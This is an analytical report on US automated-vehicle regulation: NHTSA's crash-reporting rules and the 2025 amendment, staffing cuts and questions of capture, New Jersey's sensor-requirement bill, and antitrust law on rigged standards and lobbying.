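Before 2021, NHTSA learned about crashes involving automation from news reports, the police, or companies that chose to tell it. It then issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires the companies it names, currently 106, to report certain crashes. The order covers crashes in which an ADS or Level 2 system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report even unverified allegations. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

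The crash reports have led to enforcement. By December 2024 NHTSA had received data on more than 2,700 crashes, and the data had influenced ten investigations of six companies and nine recalls by four, according to Reuters' *Trump team wants to scrap car-crash reporting rule that Tesla opposes*. Two former NHTSA employees told Reuters that the reports were crucial to the investigations behind Tesla's 2023 driver-assistance recalls. NHTSA also fined Cruise $1.5 million over its reporting of the San Francisco crash in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

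A company has to report only the crashes it hears about. Tesla's cars send data to the company almost at once, while some other carmakers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, says companies do not have to gather more details after the initial report. A carmaker that collects less data can therefore look safer. MPR News (2025) gave Tesla's better data and its larger number of cars using such systems as possible reasons why it accounted for more than four in five reported Level 2 crashes. Tesla's complaint that the figures make it look worse than its competitors is partly fair, and NHTSA warns against using them to compare companies.

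### What the 2025 amendment dropped

On April 24, 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced an amendment to the order, which took effect on June 16. It made these main changes:

- Carmakers no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing. They must still report it if someone died or went to the hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies with an ADS must still report tow-aways.
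- Companies with an ADS no longer have to report most crashes with damage of $1,000 or less in which another vehicle hit theirs.
- The deadline for the most severe crashes went from one day to five.
- Companies no longer have to file monthly reports when they have no crashes, updates when they have no news, or reports that duplicate another company's.

NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on crash reports, down from 31,319. It argues that the crashes it dropped from the reporting requirement seldom led to any follow-up. This is plausible for crashes in which another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here’s Why That Matters* replied that minor incidents can reveal a pattern early.

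The change to tow-aways caused the most controversy because of Tesla. The Associated Press, in *Tesla Could Benefit the Most From New NHTSA Rules* (2025), found that Tesla accounted for more than 800 of the 1,040 Level 2 crashes reported in the previous 12 months. One analyst expected Tesla's count to fall significantly, and another called the change a win for Tesla and a loss for Waymo. NHTSA replied that the change hurt no ADS company and that driverless vehicles need stronger safety protocols.

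The effect on Tesla's count was probably modest. NHTSA said that only 8 percent of all crashes reported under the old rules were Level 2 tow-aways that met no other reporting condition. *Tesla won't have to report as many Level 2 crashes* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety counted 240 such crashes among Tesla's 2,030, or 12 percent. Both figures are uncertain because companies had left the towing field mostly blank.

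The total number of reports did not fall either. From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving an ADS and 787 alleged Level 2 crashes. The Level 2 reports came in at a rate of about 1,450 a year, up from 1,040 in the year before the rules changed. More drivers were presumably using the systems, and the old rules would have produced even more reports.

### What outsiders cannot check

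NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, but companies may claim that three fields are confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. The agency then withholds those fields unless its chief counsel rejects the claim. Outsiders need all three to judge whether the software was at fault. Without the version, for example, they cannot tell whether an update made a system worse.

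A company may have a good reason to ask that its crash narratives be kept confidential, since a detailed narrative could reveal how its software makes decisions. But companies that disclose more expose themselves to more criticism. In 2025 Tesla claimed confidentiality for the narratives of its robotaxi crashes, while Waymo let the public read its own. The IIHS researchers could judge Waymo's crashes one by one because they had the narratives, but nobody outside Tesla and the government could do the same for Tesla's robotaxis.

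Michael Brooks (2026) of the Center for Auto Safety told Congress that the order lets manufacturers redact widely without a reasonable claim of confidentiality. NHTSA disagrees, noting that it limits confidentiality claims to the three fields and reviews each claim. State transport departments in Virginia and Texas also raised concerns about the public data. NHTSA answered that federal law bars it from sharing the confidential parts with third parties, including states. A state may therefore have to ask the company why a robotaxi crashed on its roads.

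In May 2026 NHTSA also turned down requests to collect companies' mileage and to have the reports independently verified. It described the crash-reporting order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and said that verification would delay the reports. It can still ask for mileage in an investigation, and it checks for missing crashes using police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. These arguments are reasonable for an enforcement tool. But NHTSA now has to write a driving standard too, and knowing how often each company's vehicles crash per mile would help it do that.

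The agency refused some industry requests in the same notice, including one commenter's request to drop Level 2 systems from the order and Auto Innovators' request to give companies five business days to report instead of five calendar days.

The order expires in April 2028, three years after the amendment and about nine months before NHTSA's target for the driving standard. The agency is working on a regulation to make the reporting permanent. Until that regulation is finished, as Brooks pointed out, an administration could revoke the order at any time.

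### Fewer people to check the companies' work

NHTSA's staff fell 30 percent, from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), which draws partly on a Congressional Research Service report. The first cuts came in February 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, was reducing staff across the government. Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* reported that NHTSA lost 70 to 80 people, including half of a small team that oversaw the safety of self-driving cars.

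An NHTSA spokesman told Fortune (2025) that the agency had kept the positions critical to saving lives and was "still considerably larger today than it was four years ago". The spokesman said NHTSA had grown by 30 percent under President Biden, which would mean it had a little over 600 employees before that growth. It has since shrunk below that level. Most of the later losses came from a buyout program, under which staff numbers were due to fall from 772 to 555, according to Allwork.Space's *U.S. Auto Safety Agency To Lose Over 25% Of Workforce* (2025). Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees and would rehire in some areas if necessary.

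The agency still has an Office of Automation Safety, which handles exemptions and rulemaking, but it is unclear how many people work there now. NHTSA's organizational chart from Morrison's tenure lists several senior posts as vacant, including deputy administrator and assistant chief counsel for vehicle safety standards. The counsel vacancy is a problem because the agency is about to write a standard that has to survive in court. The agency's workload is also growing. NHTSA expects companies to report around 9,100 crashes a year over the next three years, nearly four times the rate in late 2025.

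An agency with too few engineers to repeat a company's analysis tends to accept it or ask the company for more, even when no one is pressuring the agency. Companies' assumptions can then end up in a federal test because no one at NHTSA had time to replace them.

NHTSA was struggling long before 2025. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023), the transportation department's internal auditor, reviewed a sample of 35 NHTSA defect investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021. Motor1 reported that 33 of them missed the agency's deadlines of 120 days for a preliminary investigation and a year for a full one. An earlier audit found that the staff who interpreted statistical tests of safety data had no training in statistics, according to *DOT Issues Scathing Internal Report of NHTSA's Defect Investigation Processes*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

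The agency has been just as slow with rules. Congress ordered 22 between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 NHTSA had finished six, all of them late. In 2024 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that an update to the government's crash-rating program was still unfinished after more than a decade. These delays happened under presidents of both parties and often suited carmakers, which makes it hard to tell from outside whether an agency is weak or captured.

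### People who move between the agency and industry

Jonathan Morrison was NHTSA's chief counsel in the first Trump administration, then worked for Apple, which was developing a car at the time, and returned in 2025 to run the agency. Two earlier administrators took industry jobs after running the agency. Mark Rosekind left in 2017 and joined Zoox to run its safety work, and David Strickland became the spokesman for a self-driving coalition that included Google, Ford and Uber.

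When people move between NHTSA and the companies it regulates, the agency gains staff who understand the technology, and the companies gain people who know how the agency works. But officials may go easy on possible future employers, and former officials may get a better hearing than strangers would. Toyota is the best-known example. In 2010 Bloomberg reported that two former NHTSA employees working for the carmaker had helped persuade the agency to end investigations into cars that accelerated unexpectedly. In an internal presentation from 2009, Toyota's Washington office had counted a limited recall it negotiated with the agency as a saving of more than $100 million. Toyota clearly valued its relationship with the agency highly, but this does not establish that the agency would have decided differently without the two men.

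Research on other agencies has produced mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who left for private firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. An official who hopes to work for Waymo might therefore either go easy on the company or try to impress it with skilled enforcement.

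### Musk's government role

Musk advised President Trump and led DOGE from January to May 2025, while NHTSA was investigating Tesla. The agency had opened an investigation in October 2024 into 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, after four crashes, one of them fatal. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had accused NHTSA of holding back self-driving technology with its investigations and recalls. He had also spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump.

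Musk had an obvious conflict of interest, but it is much less clear whether he acted on it. The White House said he would excuse himself from matters where his interests conflicted with DOGE's work. Carrier Management reported that NHTSA promised to keep enforcing the law on all manufacturers, and that the nominee for deputy transportation secretary promised a fair and objective approach to the Tesla investigations.

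The staff cuts also may not have helped Tesla. One of its managers called the dismissal of the self-driving specialists "sheer madness", according to Ars Technica's *Car safety experts at NHTSA, which regulates Tesla, axed by DOGE*. The manager thought Tesla should be lobbying for more people at NHTSA, because the company needed a national framework to expand. A more ordinary explanation for the dismissals is that DOGE mostly fired people on probation, who were easier to dismiss, and their newly created office had many of them.

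### Was the 2025 reporting change capture?

The change to crash reporting is a good case for applying Carpenter and Moss's test because both the policy and Tesla's objections to the old rule are on record.

The Safety Act aims to reduce crashes, deaths and injuries, so the public interest can fairly be defined as reporting that lets NHTSA find defects quickly without wasting its time or the companies'. Others might add that the public should be able to judge how safe each company's vehicles are. The order has never helped the public do that well, with or without the amendment, so the narrower definition is a better test of the amendment.

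The evidence that the agency moved away from the public interest is mixed. Dropping empty monthly reports and duplicates probably helped the agency. Dropping reports of Level 2 tow-away crashes is harder to defend. A car that needs a tow truck has usually had a real crash, and Brooks argues that Level 2 systems have played a part in far more deaths than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. The agency argues that vehicles without a driver need closer oversight, which justifies keeping the requirement for them but does not explain why it should end for Level 2. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the program, but said the government should have strengthened it and dealt with underreporting.

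NHTSA could settle much of this by publishing how many of its past investigations relied on a tow-away crash that met no other condition. If none or only one did, the public lost little. When the agency defended the change in May 2026, it cited its experience with thousands of reports but did not give that count.

Tesla wanted the old rule scrapped. One source told Reuters that company executives had discussed with Musk the need to push for its removal and had concluded that this would require a new administration. Trump's transition team then recommended scrapping the rule, calling it "excessive" data collection. Reuters could not determine whether Musk had any part in the recommendation, and Musk, Tesla and the transition team did not respond to its questions.

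Other carmakers had complained too. Auto Innovators (2021), which does not represent Tesla, told NHTSA that a single report due within five days would reduce the burden on companies. The agency dropped its one-day deadline four years later. An administration that was cutting regulations everywhere might have done this without hearing from Tesla or Auto Innovators. And Tesla did not get what it reportedly wanted, because the order still covers Level 2 systems.

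The record suggests that Tesla had a motive and an opportunity to influence the change, and that the change caused a small loss of useful information. It does not establish that Tesla caused the change. Emails, meeting records or early drafts from the first months of 2025 might show that it did, and Congress, the inspector general or a public records lawsuit could uncover them. Even if Tesla did cause it, this would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the order still helps NHTSA find defects.

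### Investigations and recalls since then

NHTSA has continued to act against the companies it supposedly favors. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted many crash reports months late, which Tesla blamed on a fault in its data collection. That October it began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations such as running red lights. It also investigated Waymo's behavior around school buses, and Waymo recalled its software in December. In July 2026 the transportation department warned developers that driverless vehicles that cannot deal safely with emergency crews endanger the public, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

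Crash reports led to seven investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026, compared with ten investigations and nine recalls in the first three and a half years. The annual rate of each more than doubled, although many more automated vehicles were also on the road. If the amendment was meant to keep the agency from detecting safety problems, it has not succeeded so far.

NHTSA's investigations and recalls of Tesla and Waymo vehicles are good evidence that neither company controls its enforcement. The evidence would be stronger if recalls did the companies more harm. When a company can fix a fault with a software update, a recall may bring it little more than some bad publicity, so the agency can order or prompt several without hurting the company much. Opening an investigation also takes less work than finishing one, which NHTSA has often been slow to do.

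How the agency enforces its rules is also a poor guide to how it will write the driving standard. An investigator has to explain what went wrong in a particular crash or complaint, but the people writing a standard start with a list of possible tests, and a company can get one removed without anyone outside noticing. The driving standard is weak evidence of whether the agency depends on the companies, since it would put new demands on them but carmakers have also asked for it.

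## Rules that shut out a competitor

A company can honestly and legally use a safety rule against a competitor by supporting a requirement that its own vehicles already meet and the competitor's do not. Such a rule may also make the roads safer, so the company's motive does not settle whether the rule is good. In New Jersey, a bill on driverless cars would allow Waymo's robotaxis into the state but keep Tesla's out. At the federal level, critics accuse NHTSA of tailoring its proposals to Tesla.

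### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can gain from a rule that makes its own product more expensive, provided the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals then have to charge more or sell less, so the company can raise its own price, win some of their customers, or both. This is less risky than selling at a loss to drive a rival out of business, because the company earns more from the start and gains even if the rival survives.

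Suppose two robotaxi companies serve a city. Company A's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and each ride costs the company $12. Company B uses only cameras, and each ride costs it $9. The price of a ride is $30 minus $1 for every thousand rides the two companies offer per day, and each company offers the number of rides that earns it the most, given what the other offers. If c_A and c_B are the costs per ride, A's daily profit in thousands of dollars works out as

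profit of A = ((30 − 2c_A + c_B) / 3)²

Now the city requires all three kinds of sensors, along with some new paperwork. This adds $1 to the cost of A's rides and $5 to the cost of B's.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A's cost per ride | $12 | $13 |
| B's cost per ride | $9 | $14 |
| Price of a ride | $17 | $19 |
| A's rides per day | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| B's rides per day | 8,000 | 5,000 |
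| A's daily profit | $25,000 | $36,000 |
| B's daily profit | $64,000 | $25,000 |

A's profit rises by 44 percent although its costs have gone up. In this model, A gains whenever the rule costs B more than twice as much per ride as it costs A. If the rule kept B out altogether, A could charge $21.50 and earn about $72,000 a day.

The rule could still be worth having. Each day, riders lose about $24,000 through higher fares and rides they no longer take, and the companies' combined profit falls by $28,000. If the extra sensors prevent injuries worth more than $52,000 a day, the city gains overall, whatever A's reasons for supporting the rule. If they prevent none, the rule raises A's profit at the expense of riders and B.

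Politicians also need a public reason to pass such a rule. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, gave the best-known account in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the bans, and the two groups did not have to meet.

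*Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes a more serious example involving the Clean Air Act. In 1977 Congress amended the act to require new coal power plants to remove a percentage of the sulfur from their emissions, even if they burned low-sulfur coal from the western states. Environmental groups supported the change, and so did eastern coal producers, whose high-sulfur coal would otherwise have lost customers. A plain limit on emissions would have let each plant choose the cheapest way to comply.

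### The New Jersey bill

A 2019 New Jersey law set up a task force on driverless cars. The task force published its report in March 2020, on the day the state confirmed its first case of COVID-19, and almost everyone forgot about it. State Senator Andrew Zwicker, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and a chief sponsor of that law, tried again in October 2025. His bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 4702* (2025), proposed a five-year pilot program with a trained driver in every car. It did not mention lidar or radar, or specify a number of sensors.

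Almost all the lobbyists who testified in November asked for changes. Matt Walsh, who handles state and local policy for Waymo in the region, told senators that the bill would put New Jersey "out of scope for Waymo in the next three years", according to Andrew Zwicker's *Hillsborough Lawmaker Introduces Bill to Establish Self-Driving Vehicle Pilot Program* (2025). His objection was predictable because Waymo's business depends on having no driver. The bill cleared one committee and stalled.

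Zwicker reintroduced it in January 2026. On May 11 the Senate Transportation Committee adopted a much longer text, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), which shortens the pilot to three years and allows cars without a driver. Its main conditions are:

- Each car must have cameras and "two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, so that it can still come to a safe stop. In practice this means lidar and radar.
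- Before removing the driver, a company must test for 50,000 miles within the intended operational design domain. It must also complete 50,000 miles on New Jersey's public roads with a person in the driver's seat and no major incident that was the car's fault. The text leaves unclear whether the same miles count for both.
- A person must be able to take control at any time, for example with the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel.
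- Each vehicle needs at least $5 million of liability cover.
- Driverless cars may not enter school zones, construction zones or areas with many pedestrian collisions.

Tesla's robotaxis have only cameras, so they would fail the first condition. Waymo's and Zoox's have all three kinds of sensor, but Zoox's have no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals, so they would presumably fail the rules on supervised miles and manual control. The bill would therefore be better for Waymo than for either rival. The manual-control clause was already in the bill in October 2025, when Zwicker expected a driver in every car, so it was probably left over from that version and not meant to exclude Zoox.

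The bill has drawbacks for Waymo, though. Robotaxis could use only roads that the state designates, and having to avoid every school zone would mean some long detours in a city. *NJ Senate Committee Gives Driverless Cars Green Light* (DiFilippo, 2026) reports that the New Jersey Chamber of Commerce warned that the ban on pedestrian-heavy areas would exclude the places with the most demand. Another business group objected to the insurance requirement because few companies could afford it. The requirement would do little to stop Tesla or Alphabet but might stop a start-up, so both large companies could gain from it.

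Completing 50,000 supervised miles is weak evidence of safety. In the IIHS study, human drivers had about four crashes of the kind they would normally report to the police per million miles, or 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A system that crashed five times as often would still have a 37 percent chance of finishing the supervised miles without such a crash. The person in the driver's seat would also prevent some of the crashes that the test is supposed to reveal. A large company could easily meet the requirement, since ten cars driving 100 miles a day would finish in 50 days.

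### Who wanted the sensor clause

Zwicker became enthusiastic about driverless cars after riding in a Waymo in Phoenix. According to DeMattia in *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech*, he does not think there is enough evidence that one type of sensor plus software can handle the situations that people can. He has denied that the bill is "anti-Tesla". His concern about relying on one type of sensor is consistent with the clause, which requires the extra sensors as a backup for failed cameras.

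Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States (SAVE-US), a nonprofit campaign group, also had a part in the bill. The bill's framework mirrors the group's recommendations, according to Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla’s camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo*. Shua Sanchez, the group's national campaign director, testified that the bill would give New Jersey the country's strongest safety rules for these vehicles. In its launch announcement, carried in CBT News' *Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere SAVE-US launches national effort*, SAVE-US accused companies of deceptively marketing driver-assistance systems as "self-driving" and of testing on public roads with almost no oversight. The marketing complaint mainly concerns Tesla.

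SAVE-US could be a Baptist in Yandle's sense, supporting the bill out of sincere concern for safety, or it could be taking money from a bootlegger, a company that would profit from the bill. News coverage of the bill has not identified SAVE-US's funders. Legislators should know if one of Tesla's competitors is paying for the campaign, but that would not change how useful lidar is in fog.

Waymo openly lobbied on the bill, and its representative was among the nine people who testified in May, all in favor. By then the bill allowed driverless cars, the change Waymo had needed in November, so the company had good reason to support it with or without the sensor clause. The public record does not show that Waymo asked for that clause, which was added between October and May. The legislature's published versions of the bill do not identify who suggested it.

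Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, over twice as much as a year earlier and well ahead of Tesla and Zoox, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). Uber, which spent a similar amount, wants regulators to bring in driverless taxis in stages, while Waymo wants a faster rollout. A slow rollout might be the more cautious policy, but it would raise Waymo's costs more than Uber's because Uber can keep using human drivers in the meantime.

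Car dealers also have a stake in the rules. The task force overseeing the pilot would have nine members, including one developer of autonomous vehicles and one dealer, according to New Jersey Globe's *Senate panel approves bill that would create autonomous vehicle pilot program*. The seven-member version that the committee considered in November had no seat for a dealer. Dealers have fought Tesla's direct sales to buyers for years, and a separate bill from October 2026 would repeal the New Jersey law that allows those sales (Amendment's *S4750 New Jersey* summarizes the text). That bill protects dealers from a competitor and has no obvious connection with how safely a car drives. The developer's seat matters more for robotaxis, because the company that fills it would help oversee its own rivals.

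### Tesla's campaign and the latest votes

Nobody spoke against the bill at the May hearing. In June, Tesla began a public campaign asking New Jersey residents to write to their legislators. On its campaign page, *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, the company calls the bill "anti-competitive favoritism" and asks for a technology-neutral pilot open to all qualified companies. By mid-June it was also collecting signatures, according to Tesla North's *Tesla is Calling on Fans to Fight a New Jersey Bill* (2026).

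The campaign produced about 4,000 emails to Zwicker's office in one day. Many came from owners who feared the state would disable the driver-assistance features in their own cars. Zwicker replied that the bill covers only fully driverless commercial vehicles. Owners could indeed keep using their systems, but another section would bar carmakers from marketing a partial system in a way that implies the car can drive itself. That could affect how Tesla sells Full Self-Driving in New Jersey.

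Some of Tesla's other arguments are weaker. The company cites a figure that human error accounts for 94 percent of serious crashes, but that figure comes from a NHTSA survey of the last failure before each crash and doesn't show which sensors a robotaxi needs. Tesla also objects that the bill offers no route to commercial service. A company could carry paying passengers without a driver once the state authorized it, although the whole law would expire after the state reported on the pilot, with the report due within six months of the pilot's end. Tesla's demand that the state judge vehicles by results is much stronger, because federal law requires NHTSA to do the same.

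In July, the New Jersey Globe opinion piece *New Jersey's self-driving car bill would block out the people* argued that the bill would exclude the most affordable service and so hurt people without a car. But the head of the National Federation of the Blind of New Jersey had testified for the bill in May because it would at least bring driverless cars to the state.

The Senate committee approved its bill unanimously on May 11. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records that an Assembly committee approved its own version on June 1, and that each bill then went to a committee that reviews spending. The Assembly's spending committee had scheduled its bill for June 23, according to FastDemocracy's *A 3968* (2026). Neither chamber seems to have held a floor vote by early December.

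A nearly identical bill is pending in New York, according to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla's Robotaxi with one line about sensors*. Together the two bills would close one of the richest taxi markets in the country to companies whose vehicles rely only on cameras. Waymo has also lobbied heavily in New York. Streetsblog (2026) reports that Waymo and Uber spent more than $15 million lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026. Uber spent $10.3 million of that, mostly on a car insurance campaign, which leaves about $5 million for Waymo. Waymo wants permission to run robotaxis in the state, but the spending figures do not show whether it also supports the sensor requirement.

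Other governments have restricted robotaxis without choosing between designs. A bill in Washington, D.C., would cap their number and tax them 15 cents a mile, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). A cap can still help whichever company gets its vehicles on the road first.

### Is driving with only cameras less safe?

Elon Musk argues that extra sensors make a car less safe because they can contradict each other, and that people drive with vision alone. Leaving out lidar and radar also makes the car cheaper, which could put more driverless cars on the road sooner. Waymo, Zoox and Nuro use several types of sensor. Cameras work poorly in glare, heavy rain and fog, and dirt can cover a lens, while radar can work in fog and lidar emits its own light.

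Koopman told The Verge that a car needs lidar today to run around the clock on most public roads in New Jersey. He also warns that a small test fleet can hide flaws that appear when a company goes from 100 vehicles to 10,000. He argues that human brains do more than current software with visual input because people understand what they see. That judgment could become outdated during the three-year pilot.

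Crash data partly support Koopman's concern. NHTSA opened its October 2024 investigation of Full Self-Driving after four crashes in conditions that reduced visibility, such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. But four crashes do not give a rate, and a person was supposed to be watching the road in each car. Electrek also cites a demonstration in which a camera-only system drove into a fake wall that a car with lidar detected. The demonstration shows that the weakness exists, but not how often it matters on real roads.

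The Next Web judges the two companies by fleet size, with 42 driverless Teslas in Texas and 577 authorized Waymos. The gap is good evidence that Waymo is ahead, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because Waymo also started earlier and differs from Tesla in its software, maps and choice of streets. Tesla's crash rate would be more informative, but Tesla does not publish the driverless mileage needed to calculate it. The cleanest experiment would be to run the same vehicle through the same scenarios with its lidar and radar on and then off. Waymo could do this on a closed track, as could a state that wanted evidence for its rule.

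On present evidence, a backup for the cameras is a reasonable precaution. The case for requiring two backups is weaker. If the danger is camera failure, one independent sensor that can bring the car to a safe stop is enough, and Koopman's quoted remark is about lidar alone. A second backup might help in fog thick enough to weaken lidar. Under New Jersey's rule, a company that added only lidar or only radar would still fail. The two-backup requirement matches what the leading companies already fit.

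New Jersey could also write a test based on the purpose of the clause. An inspector would cover or blind the cameras while the car was moving, put an obstacle in its path, and check whether it stopped in time. Tesla might well fail if every camera were blocked, but if the test blocked only one or two, as mud or low sun would, it might pass using the others. The state could then cite the result, and Tesla could no longer claim that legislators had banned its technology without testing it.

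### The charge that federal rules favor Tesla

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system will drive. On October 23, it proposed lighting specifications, including cyan lights, for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). Carter called the lighting changes "conveniently Tesla-specific". According to the article's summary, Tesla is the only company with a car that has no steering wheel.

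That premise is wrong, because Zoox's taxis also have no steering wheel and the company has launched paid service in Las Vegas, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Jacks Up Lobbying In Washington, DC* (2026). Under the brake proposal, Zoox would no longer need its temporary exemption from the same requirement. Mercedes-Benz has already used cyan lights of this kind on cars with its Level 3 system, and SAE has recommended a similar color for years.

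Tesla probably still stands to gain the most. It is already producing the Cybercab in volume and has not asked for an exemption, which would cap the number of cars and let NHTSA set conditions. But a rule can help one company more than others because it plans to build more cars. NHTSA also started this work well before Musk had influence in Washington, since it changed the crash-protection standards for vehicles without manual controls in 2022, under President Biden.

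The brake change also raises nobody's costs. Waymo may lose some advantage if more competitors can enter the market, but its vehicles remain legal and cost the same as before. Removing an obstacle usually increases competition, so any objection has to be about safety. The proposal keeps the existing stopping distances, which answers most of that objection for the brakes.

Critics have a stronger case against the windshield proposal. NHTSA first planned to exclude vehicles with outward-facing cameras or sensors behind the glass, then dropped that limit. Tesla mounts its forward cameras behind the windshield, while Zoox puts its main sensors on the outside of the vehicle, so the change matters much more for cars like Tesla's. The agency's stated reason, its power over defects, may be the whole explanation, but records of its meetings or earlier drafts could show whether Tesla asked for the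 change.

### The ban on Chinese cars

Congress is considering a much broader exclusion, the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. Members of both parties and both chambers announced an agreement on the act on December 3, 2026. The House was due to vote the following week, according to Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026). Tariffs and technology restrictions already keep Chinese cars out in practice, so the act would mainly make the exclusion harder to reverse.

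The security argument for banning Chinese cars is that modern cars collect a lot of data and receive software updates from their manufacturers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices". But he and his colleagues were equally open about the economic motive. In the Select Committee on the CCP's announcement, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), he said that Congress could not wait until the cars arrived and "undercut our market like they have in Europe". Debbie Dingell, whose Michigan district includes many auto workers, cited subsidies and slave labor.

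A Chinese carmaker could not comply by changing its design, because the ban depends on where the product comes from. The reason is that a laboratory can inspect the software a car has today but not an update that a foreign government might order next year. In most safety rules, a ban based on origin would be a sign of protectionism. Congress could address part of the risk more narrowly by requiring carmakers to store data in the United States and let an American company control the updates. Those requirements would be hard to enforce, and they would let in the low-priced cars that the sponsors want to keep out.

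The ban could also affect competition between American companies. The Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds the base vehicle for Waymo's newest robotaxi, and Waymo adds its own driving system in the United States. If the final text covers such vehicles, Waymo will have to find another supplier, while Tesla and Zoox will not, because they build their own vehicles. The sponsors had said they would publish the text in the first week of December.

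### When rigging a private standard is illegal

Companies also exclude rivals through private standards, and two Supreme Court cases limit this. The first, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold a version with a short time delay and won an important customer in 1971.

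The engineering society wrote the boiler code that nearly every state had adopted. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the subcommittee responsible for the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped plan a letter asking the society whether a cutoff with a time delay complied. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply suggested that a device with a delay would not be safe enough, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed it to customers as proof that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

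Hydrolevel later sold its assets for salvage value. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the society was liable under antitrust law, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. The volunteers had appeared to speak for the society, and the majority wanted to give it a reason to monitor them. The conspirators had used an interpretation of the code, without changing its text. Automated driving standards will also need many interpretations, which could be misused in the same way.

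*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) involved competing makers of steel and plastic pipe for electrical wiring. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that most states and many cities adopt. A panel of its experts had agreed to allow plastic pipe, subject to a vote of the members at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipe, and its allies spent more than $100,000 getting 230 people to join the association and attend. Most of the recruits knew little about the subject. Group leaders told them when to vote, using walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

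The Court ruled against Allied Tube, seven to two, even though the steel companies had broken none of the association's rules and may have been sincere when they said they were worried about toxic fumes from burning plastic. The majority wrote that a company may try to persuade a standards body with technical evidence, but may not bias the process by filling the body with voters who share its financial interest.

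These rulings apply to groups such as SAE and UL, which write standards for automated vehicles. If a committee of lidar users published a standard requiring lidar, and insurers then refused to cover cars without it, Tesla might have a case. It would need evidence that the committee had acted to exclude it, rather than made an honest engineering decision that went against it. Since 2004, a federal law has limited the damages that standards bodies themselves can owe if they notify the government of their work.

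### Why lobbying the government is mostly legal

Antitrust law treats lobbying a legislature or an agency differently. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned against truckers with publicity that seemed to come from independent citizens' groups. They helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Supreme Court found no antitrust violation, although the railroads wanted to damage their competitors and had misled the public. It reasoned that people have a right to petition their government, and that officials need to hear from those with something at stake.

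The protection applies even when officials favor the company. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), a company with close ties to city leaders and about 95 percent of the local billboard market supported restrictions on new billboards, which hurt a newcomer much more than the company. The Court held that the company was immune and refused to make an exception for a conspiracy with officials. Antitrust law still covers a "sham", in which a company uses the process itself to harm a rival, for example by filing baseless objections to delay a permit. Bribery and lying to a federal agency remain crimes under other laws.

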